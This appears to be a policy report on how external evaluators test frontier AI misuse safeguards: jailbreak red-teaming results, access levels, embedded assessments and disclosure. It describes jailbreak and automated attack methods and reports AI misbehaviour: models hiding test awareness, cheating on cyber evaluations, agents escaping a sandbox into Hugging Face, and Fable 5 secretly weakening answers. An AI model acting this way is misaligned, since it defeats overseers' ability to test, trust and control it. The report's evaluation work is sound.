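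Anthropic's own test of Fable 5's cyber safeguards shows why speed of detection matters. It used ExploitBench, in which a model has up to 300 turns per attempt to build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The 99% detection rate is impressive, though the benchmark doesn't test jailbreaking. An evaluator would also want to know what the model had produced before the safeguards flagged it, and whether an attacker could have kept that output.

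To test monitoring, outsiders could spread a harmful task over several sessions and accounts, then record how long the developer takes to react and how much of the task is complete by then. They could also try to return after a ban. They need the developer's agreement, because otherwise they would be breaking its rules and might lose their accounts. Ideally, the monitoring staff wouldn't know when the test was happening.

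Evaluators should try more than one style of attack. A monitor that catches every clumsy attacker may miss a patient one, and an evaluator who tested only clumsy attacks would then overrate it. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy can make tests of monitors misleading.

### Retesting after repairs

When testers find a weakness, the developer usually tries to fix it, which makes the original result out of date. A retest should include the attack that worked, close variants of it and the set of legitimate requests. The variants show whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only one example of it. The legitimate requests show whether the safeguards now block more legitimate use, as they noticeably did after Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June.

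Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that government testers developed against the company's classifiers. Anthropic says it made more fundamental changes instead of just patching that attack. If so, a retest with only the original attack would have understated the improvement and could not have distinguished it from a patch.

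### What AISI's testers have found

As of December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but the effort required had changed a lot. AISI measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

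That improvement doesn't extend to every model or every subject. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies), an AISI researcher puts the jailbreak time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says that models released for download are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them.

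AISI's 2026 tests covered cyber safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. In June, AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, using manual and automated attacks as well as cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its testers could get single answers on finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one.

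| System | Subject | Effort | What the testers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including tasks with many steps |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | A few hours | Single harmful answers |
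| Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | About 2 more days | Parts of longer attacks, but not reliably whole ones |

The table's figures aren't comparable enough to show a trend, because their subjects and definitions of success differ. The biology figures are one expert's working time, whereas the Fable 5 figures count time since a team received access. AISI warns that its Fable 5 results are interim, that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks, and that the times don't measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models.

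The Fable 5 result also doesn't show whether Anthropic's classifiers performed as expected. If withstanding "several days" of attack means allowing no harmful answers, they failed on the first day. If it means preventing complete attacks, they had not yet failed when Fable 5 launched, though AISI had not finished testing. Anthropic's summary, that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, fits only the second reading well.

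Expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For anyone who can obtain or rebuild such a tool, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power and account bans than on skill.

### Independent tests and bug bounties

Independent teams usually have less access than AISI, but automation lets them test far more requests. Franco (2026), who leads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), used an attacker model to test Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 without involving a human expert. The most effective automated attack got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests and from Fable 5 on at most 6.1%. Across all the attacks, a panel of judges confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5.

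The successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement, and most of them adapted to the model's replies. Fixed disguises for harmful requests hardly worked, according to the institute's page on the study, AI4I's *A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). An evaluator who tried only a published list of old jailbreaks would therefore have formed a much better impression of both models.

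Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. The study supports the claim that an attacker who sends many requests will get some harmful answers. It doesn't show a universal jailbreak, since the best attack on Fable 5 succeeded on 6.1% of requests. That figure is a poor estimate of how often harmful cyber requests would succeed, because the study's requests covered many kinds of harm, while Anthropic built Fable 5's extra classifiers for only a few subjects, including cyber.

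Bug bounties pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan started two competitions, a private one targeting Fable 5 and a public one targeting Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. By 5 June, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part and how independent their attempts were. Bounties attract a wider range of attackers than one company could hire and give them a reason to keep trying. However, someone who could sell a universal jailbreak for more than the prize might not submit it. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 itself through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws.

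### How a result can mislead

The version under test may not be the one people use. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model from a system, which also includes the safety filters and everything else around the model. One model can be part of several systems with different risks. In the public bounty, for instance, the stand-in had the same classifier as Fable 5, but its first filter, which reads the model's internal activity, was a separate version trained on Opus 4.8. A jailbreak might therefore work on the stand-in but fail on Fable 5, or vice versa.

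Late changes cause the same problem. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI found its jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour result applies to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and nobody outside could say how much better the new ones were. Results can also become outdated when a developer releases a new model. Anthropic says its later model, Claude Opus 5, has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it permits more work on flaws in source code. Tests of Fable 5 are still relevant to Opus 5, except for the tasks that Anthropic now allows.

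Testing before launch can catch some of these differences in time to act on them. Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI can still find weaknesses after release, but attackers may find them first.

Automated graders introduce another error, which grows with the size of the test. Suppose an attacker model makes 10,000 attempts and 100 of them produce harmful answers. If the grader identifies all 100 but also labels 1% of the harmless answers as harmful, it reports 199 successes, about half of them false. A panel of graders reduces this problem only if its members make different mistakes. AISI calibrates its automated graders against scores from human experts. For a safeguard test, experts should check a sample of the attempts graded as failures as well as those graded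 as successes, because a grader may miss a harmful answer in an unusual form.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, did this at significant rates and didn't always mention it in its reasoning. In a UK AISI experiment in April 2026, an AI agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures. A model that suspects it is in a safety test might refuse more often than it would with a real criminal, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also help more readily because it believes the target is imaginary. Classifiers separate from the model may be less affected, so it's useful to record which safeguard stopped each attempt.

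Models can also cheat on long tasks. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal through a fault in the test environment, testers may count the attack as successful even though the model never did the dangerous work. They can avoid this by reading a sample of the transcripts.

Testers' accounts may be exempt from the bans that real attackers face, which lets testers work without interruption. Suppose a jailbreak takes 400 failed attempts to find and the developer bans ordinary users after 20. The testers finish in an afternoon, while an attacker needs 20 accounts. If each account takes a day to obtain, the attack takes almost three weeks, and the test greatly understates how well the safeguards work. If bans are easy to evade, the test understates this only slightly, but a test with exempt accounts doesn't measure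 how easy they are to evade.

Finally, testers may fail to find a jailbreak because they ran out of time. If AISI had stopped after five hours with GPT-5.5, it might have reported finding no universal jailbreak. An accurate report would give a lower limit on the effort needed, for example that a team of three found nothing in 50 person-hours and was still making progress when it stopped. Continued progress matters because a result is more worrying if the testers were still improving their attack than if they had run out of ideas. When Fable 5 launched, AISI was still modifying its attack and thought the changes might let it complete long tasks.

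### Fable 5's hidden weakening of answers

All of these tests assume that outsiders can tell when a safeguard has intervened. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it had a safeguard designed to go unnoticed. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, when Fable 5 detected that a user was developing frontier AI models, it gave a weaker answer without telling them. The safeguard did not apply to cyber misuse. Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

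Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Developers noticed the hidden behaviour within hours and objected strongly. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called it "appalling". Within two days, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised to make every fallback to Opus 4.8 visible to users.

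Suppose an evaluator had given 100 AI development tasks to the original Fable 5. The unrestricted model could have completed 70, but the hidden safeguard reduced this to 45, the same score as the previous model. The evaluator would have concluded that the new model was no better than the old one at this work. If the blocks had been visible, the evaluator could instead have set the blocked tasks aside and reported that those results did not measure the model's ability.

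A hidden safeguard against cyber misuse would cause the same confusion in a jailbreak test. The testers might receive an exploit that doesn't run and decide that the model can't write one, when their jailbreak has actually failed. They could also report a successful bypass that gave an attacker nothing useful. Developers have a reason to hide such a safeguard, since attackers who can't tell whether they have succeeded will find it harder to improve their methods. But a developer could keep that advantage and still tell evaluators, in confidence, which answers it had weakened.

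Without the developer's help, outsiders can look for an unexplained gap in a model's performance on similar tasks. They might ask it to speed up code that trains a language model, then ask it to speed up equally difficult code for weather forecasting. If it does much worse on the first task, and older models show no such gap, a hidden safeguard is a plausible explanation, but the model could also be worse at that kind of code. Running the same tasks with the safeguard switched off would show which explanation is right, but only Anthropic or someone it gave internal access could have done that with Fable 5.

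The documents may not help an evaluator who reads them after they have been revised. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the system card's description of the hidden safeguard with a description of the visible fallback. The changelog records the revision, and a section on the model's welfare still contains some material about the original safeguard. But an evaluator who used the new description to interpret a test from 9 June would assume that Fable 5 had announced every intervention, and would mistake its weakened answers for the best it could produce.

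## The access that evaluators need

Outsiders who suspected that Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard couldn't confirm it by testing without Anthropic's help. Similarly, public tests can raise many questions about misuse safeguards that outsiders can answer only if the developer gives them more access.

Each kind of access takes developer staff time and exposes something the developer wants to protect. Evaluators therefore do better to choose a question first and then request only the access they need to answer it.

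### Matching access to the question

| Access | Question | What an evaluator can conclude | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Can a member of the public get harmful help? | One success proves that the safeguards can fail. Failures suggest how much effort an attacker would need | Why an attempt failed, and what the model could do without safeguards |
| Model with safeguards off | How much would an attacker gain by getting past them? | The model's ability on the tested tasks, and whether jailbroken answers are as good | How hard the safeguards are to evade |
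| Classifier scores and documentation | Which safeguard stopped an attempt, and how narrowly? | Where the safeguards are weak, and whether several fail together | Whether staff act on what the classifiers flag |
| Enforcement records | Does the developer notice attackers and stop them? | How long known attackers lasted, and what they got first | Attackers nobody noticed |
| Model internals | Do ordinary tests understate the model's ability? | A more reliable upper estimate of its ability | How the developer uses that estimate |
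| Staff and decision papers | How much risk did the developer accept? | The threshold staff applied, the evidence they saw and who disagreed | Whether that threshold is tolerable |

In the formula R = A × q × d, tests from an ordinary account help estimate q, an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards. Testing the model with its safeguards off helps estimate d, the added chance of serious harm once an attacker gets past them. Enforcement records give some idea of A, the number of people who try. An evaluator with all three kinds of access could estimate R, the remaining risk, but would still need the decision papers to learn how much of it the developer had agreed to accept.

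Classifier scores can show evaluators how close a blocked request came to getting through. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.80, and a tester sends 50 requests for exploits. An ordinary account would show only that all 50 were blocked, but the scores might show that 30 of them fell between 0.81 and 0.83, so slightly different wording could get them through. Attackers could use the same information, so developers have good reason to protect the scores. The firms that tried to jailbreak Astra had part of this access, because their interface showed which stage had blocked each attempt.

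Enforcement records are most useful alongside a test. If evaluators run 40 attacks from accounts that the monitoring staff don't know about, they can see which accounts lose access. The records would also show whether staff flagged the other accounts without acting, how long each flag waited for review, and whether anyone realised that the same people were behind all 40 attacks.

Evaluators need access to model internals less for testing safeguards against misuse than for measuring capability. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, attackers can't see its internals, so a jailbreak that depends on them shows little about what a criminal could do. Internals are more useful in capability tests, where an evaluator can, for example, retrain the model slightly to check whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability.

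### Access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for these requests. It separates what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have, and then defines three access levels.

- AL1 is "black-box" access with minimal information. Evaluators send requests and read the answers. They may also get the model's raw reasoning, a version without refusal training, or a way to switch the classifiers off. The developer lists its safeguards and their known weaknesses. This might suit a minor update.
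- AL2 is "grey-box" access with substantial information. Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and see how the classifiers respond to each message. The developer explains how its filters work and how often they make mistakes. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal states, and test the classifiers separately from the model. The developer may also share full internal test reports and the data it used for safety training. This might suit a release that depends on the outside results.

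The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels correspond to the code's three standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but they expect these standards to change.

The levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they fit tests of safeguards less well. Access to a model with every safeguard switched off counts as black-box access, even though it's the most revealing thing an evaluator of misuse can ask for. Two evaluators could therefore both report black-box access when one had an ordinary product and the other an unrestricted model. The lists of information omit ban records and release decisions. A misuse evaluator might want AL1 access to the model and AL3 information about its safeguards,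 but nothing about its training data. Requesting and reporting individual items is clearer than giving a level.

Deeper access also carries more risk. Evaluators can use the probabilities from grey-box access to work out details of a model's size and design, and white-box access might let them reconstruct some of its parameters. A leaked list of classifier weaknesses would directly help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

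In cyber, the unrestricted model is probably the greatest danger. An attacker who stole an evaluator's password could use every capability the safeguards are meant to block, without a jailbreak. Developers can reduce this risk with accounts that expire, logs of everything evaluators do, and permissions that cover only the agreed tests. They can also keep the model on their own servers or require evaluators to work on site.

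These precautions take up the time of staff who may have little experience with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. They conclude that companies can probably manage the risks, mostly because other industries already give outsiders access to sensitive systems. That is reasonable evidence for document rooms and temporary accounts, but weaker evidence for an unrestricted cyber model, since few auditors in other industries handle something so useful to a thief.

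### Assurance levels

How far readers should trust an evaluator's conclusion depends on more than access. An evaluator could inspect every part of a model and still have only the developer's word that it is the version customers will get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

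Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. As of January 2026, AAL-1 matches the best existing practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on company statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

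The paper includes misuse among the risks auditors should cover and warns against judging a whole company from one component. For example, an auditor might correctly find that Astra's classifiers are strong but miss that criminals can easily pass the vetting for Daybreak Blue.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of only checking the company's. This is especially important when a risk threshold is undisclosed or vague. An auditor who merely confirms that OpenAI "sufficiently minimized" a risk has adopted OpenAI's unexplained standard. If auditors state their own standard, readers can dispute it. Each finding would also come with conditions, and would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For example, a result for Fable 5's classifiers might lapse when Anthropic replaced one of them.

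The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, which could all gain work if auditing became routine. The paper proposes a separate body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, which would limit the harm from this conflict of interest.

### Time, legal protection and payment

The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to reuse existing tools because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A short test is therefore more likely to miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find.

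A longer evaluation may delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime. Evaluators can test an early version for most of the period and reserve the last few days for the final version. AISI needed a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5 because it couldn't verify the final safeguards. Evaluators also have to finish early enough for the developer to act on their findings, since a serious finding just before launch puts everyone under pressure to explain it away.

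Evaluators who test without an agreement need legal protection because they risk being sued as well as losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", promises not to punish people for safety research done in good faith. The protection would cover only those who follow established practice, because blanket protection could leave nobody liable when a careless test harms someone.

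A safe harbour for cyber might let testers request working exploits if they attack only their own machines and report jailbreaks privately. The developer could promise not to ban or sue them, but that promise wouldn't bind prosecutors or a company whose server a tester attacked by mistake. The proposal is therefore addressed to governments as well as developers.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), describes a different legal problem for evaluators working inside a company. Courts can order them to hand over what they have written, as a US court did when it made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The problem could soon arise in AI, since California sued OpenAI in November over incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement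 with four firms*. Evaluators who expect a lawyer to read their notes may write less down, and staff may be less candid with them. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer of a court order and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it can't exempt the notes from such orders.

Payment creates a more familiar conflict, because a firm that depends on developers for work may hesitate to report a problem that delays a launch. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and companies to use standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Even an unpaid evaluator may depend on developers for the free computing power and model access it needs to work.

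### Publication and redactions

An evaluator may have excellent access and still be unable to tell the public much. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles for outside assessments that OpenAI published in September 2026, under which developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Both terms are reasonable when the finding is a working jailbreak. But if an evaluator finds one on 1 March, the developer releases the model on 10 March and the report has to wait 60 days, customers will use the model for weeks without knowing about the jailbreak. Agreements should therefore set a deadline for publication and state whether the developer can release the model before the report is published.

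Some redactions matter more than others. Suppose a report concludes that testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak. The developer can remove the text of the jailbreak without affecting that conclusion. But if it removes the number of hours, readers learn only that the safeguards withstood a "substantial" effort, and can't compare the result with any threshold.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but leave editorial control with the evaluator. The developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also send the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, so that people besides the report's authors could notice if the public version was misleading.

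The GovAI paper also mentions clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings become public. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they could badly distort the published record. If ten companies hosted assessments and the three with the worst results withdrew, readers would see only the seven reassuring reports. Evaluators could limit this distortion by insisting on the right to announce that an assessment had started and that the company had withdrawn.

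### GovAI's seven design questions

Embedded assessors usually work in the developer's offices, much as outside inspectors do at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. This appeals to developers because evaluators can handle sensitive material on company premises and devices instead of over the internet. Evaluators can also ask follow-up questions quickly and compare what the company tells them with what they see.

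Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out seven questions for designing an assessment. Their recommendations are as follows.

1. What can evaluators examine? At a minimum, how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended.
2. How do they gather information? Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer should explain any refusal.
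3. How long does the assessment last? It could have a fixed or flexible length, but the paper recommends making it continuous.
4. When does it take place? Visits could be regular, unannounced, or at the developer's discretion. Under a continuous arrangement, serious incidents and major changes should also trigger targeted investigations.
5. What terms apply? Both sides should settle access rights, security, independence and legal protection in advance.
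6. What becomes public? The options run from nothing to a detailed report, which the paper recommends at least every quarter.
7. Who hears about serious problems? A senior employee should be accountable for the response, and unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. The worst should eventually go to a government body if nobody else deals with them.

How long evaluators have access could make a big difference to how they judge a release. Suppose a developer decides in January that its safeguards must withstand 100 hours of attack, finds in March that they withstand only 60, and then decides that 50 is enough. An evaluator who had access throughout would see the standard change, but one who arrives in April may see only that the safeguards passed.

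The paper suggests supervising evaluators and separating them from unrelated work, partly because they might overhear secrets or hear concerns that employees haven't raised with management. But those concerns may be among the most valuable things evaluators could learn, and few employees will share them in front of an escort. Making evaluators wait before they can join a competitor protects secrets without discouraging employees from speaking. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

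The paper focuses on risks from AI that developers use internally, so its recommendations on what to examine don't cover misuse by customers. The other six questions apply equally well to misuse safeguards.

### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses for its own AI agents.

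METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. Both researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. Evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

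In the OpenAI pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The publication terms let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether something important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

They also investigated an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site, over three visits. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Access to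 a huge archive is less useful if evaluators lack the time and staff to read it.

### OpenAI's November agreements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to commit his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their main terms, mostly taken from the long extracts quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

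| Assessor | What it assesses | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses the staff, and may withhold information on several grounds |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, samples of its output and monitoring records | Covers one run. A second assessment, of monitoring, still lacked an agreed scope |
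| Transluce, a research lab | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety documents | Can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Unwanted behaviour during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

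Apollo's assessment will test four claims in two stages. The claims are that training didn't encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Evidence could contradict each claim, so they are more useful than a general statement that a model is safe.

The claims also depend on each other. If a model could plan to subvert its controls without leaving any visible reasoning, clean records of internal use would be weak evidence that it had never tried, and Apollo might be unable to support the claim about internal use.

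An evaluator could use the same design for cyber misuse. The claims might be that a skilled attacker with a month and an ordinary account can't get a working exploit, that monitoring interrupts most attacks before they are complete, that people rarely return after a ban, and that criminals can't easily take over a vetted user's account. Evaluators who use this design may overlook risks that none of the claims cover. METR's agreement gives it more freedom to look for unexpected risks because METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run.

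Apollo will publish two reports on better terms than METR and Redwood had. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

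Information from conversations with staff is more restricted. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against a misunderstood remark, but it also lets OpenAI block a true statement that exists nowhere in writing. Staff may never have written down how they interpreted "sufficiently minimize", for example. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined, but not what the information was.

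### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter employees who want to report a concern discreetly.

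Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI agreed not to use these grounds simply to hide unfavourable data. But an assessor who hasn't seen the data may struggle to tell whether OpenAI is complying.

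Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. thezvi notes that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals involved sharing information with outside collaborators, which might make remaining staff cautious about talking to assessors even if the dismissals were justified.

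OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, but this is a better reason to restrict what evaluators take away than whom they may speak to.

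The critics are right about the wording of the promise. A typical employee doesn't need the company's permission to speak to each colleague. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that neither Apollo nor Transluce thought its pilot met the standard. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The pilots could still produce valuable findings, and OpenAI had no legal duty to host them. But readers of the reports should check which questions the assessors could not answer before taking reassurance from a lack of bad news.

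Anthropic hasn't published detailed terms like OpenAI's, so outsiders can't yet judge whether its arrangement is better or worse. Amodei described embedded evaluators as key to verifying that companies follow their stated safety practices, which is a broader task than any of OpenAI's four pilots. The main public example of such work at Anthropic is still METR's three weeks there in March, before Amodei made his commitment.

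### Which arrangements cover misuse

None of the embedded assessments described here tests whether customers can get harmful help from a released model. OpenAI says its November pilots focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Those safeguards are meant to detect or contain a model that misbehaves on its own, so a favourable report on them wouldn't show that Astra's classifiers can stop a criminal from getting harmful help.

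Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. This is less of a problem for misuse than for alignment, because attackers use the finished product and outsiders can test it. Apollo also argues that risk depends on a company's procedures as much as on the model. This applies fully to misuse, because outsiders can barely see how a company bans users, vets accounts and reviews flagged conversations.

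OpenAI's own priorities from September did include misuse. Constantin reported that the company wanted assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop users from gaining dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. It also wanted them to check whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. Such an assessment could involve reading the full Safeguards Report on Astra, reviewing a sample of flagged cyber sessions and interviewing the people who approved the release, but the November agreements don't assign that work to anyone.

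Misuse testing takes place mainly under other arrangements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming of the company's safeguards against biological misuse and reports that CAISI had evaluated its models' cyber capabilities for more than a year. CAISI separately found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. That work concerned the product's security, so it isn't evidence about whether the model would help a hacker. CAISI and UK AISI, both government institutes, have also tested Anthropic's misuse safeguards.

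OpenAI and Transluce plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is more relevant to risk thresholds than anything in the first phase. But Transluce will study alignment tests, so even full answers might not show how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards against cyber misuse are good enough.

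## What developers need to publish

Assessors with special access can see far more than everyone else, who must judge a release from what the developer publishes. A developer could publish enough in a few pages, provided readers could follow the argument for release from what the model can do to why the company accepted the remaining risk.

### A minimum disclosure

A minimum disclosure has eight items. The examples describe an imaginary cyber release, and all the figures are invented.

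1. What the company released. This means the exact model, the version of its safeguards and the dated safety framework that applied. Without them, nobody can tell which tests and promises are relevant.
2. The capability threshold and the test that decides it. Here, a model crosses the threshold if it writes working exploits for at least five of 20 fully patched systems.
3. Results with the safeguards off and on, for each type of account. The model exploits nine systems with its safeguards off, seven from a vetted account and none from an ordinary one. The safeguards also block 2% of legitimate security work.
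4. The safeguard requirement. Someone with an ordinary account, $1,000 and a week should have less than a 1% chance of getting a working exploit.
5. The testing effort, including attempts that beat the safeguards. Testers made 300 independent attempts on that budget. Two succeeded, and the developer repaired both weaknesses.
6. The residual risk, the assumptions behind it and the limit. The developer accepts up to 0.1 extra serious incidents a year. It assumes that 200 people will try to misuse the model, and that each one who gets past the safeguards has an added 5% chance of causing an incident.
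7. Who decided. The developer says who recommended the release, who approved it, whether anyone objected, and how many days they had with the final results.
8. What the developer withheld, why, and who outside the company has read it.

A reader could use this disclosure to find a problem with the release. Two successes in 300 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, twice the limit in item 4. Under the assumptions in item 6, the model might add about 0.2 incidents a year, also twice the limit. The developer could respond by repeating the 300 attempts against the repaired safeguards. If it had left the two successes out of item 5, readers would have calculated a rate of at most 1% and missed the problem.

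Developers who think nobody can estimate incidents per year well enough to publish a figure could leave it out of item 6 and publish everything else. They would then have to explain why they chose 1% for the safeguard requirement and not 5% or 0.1%.

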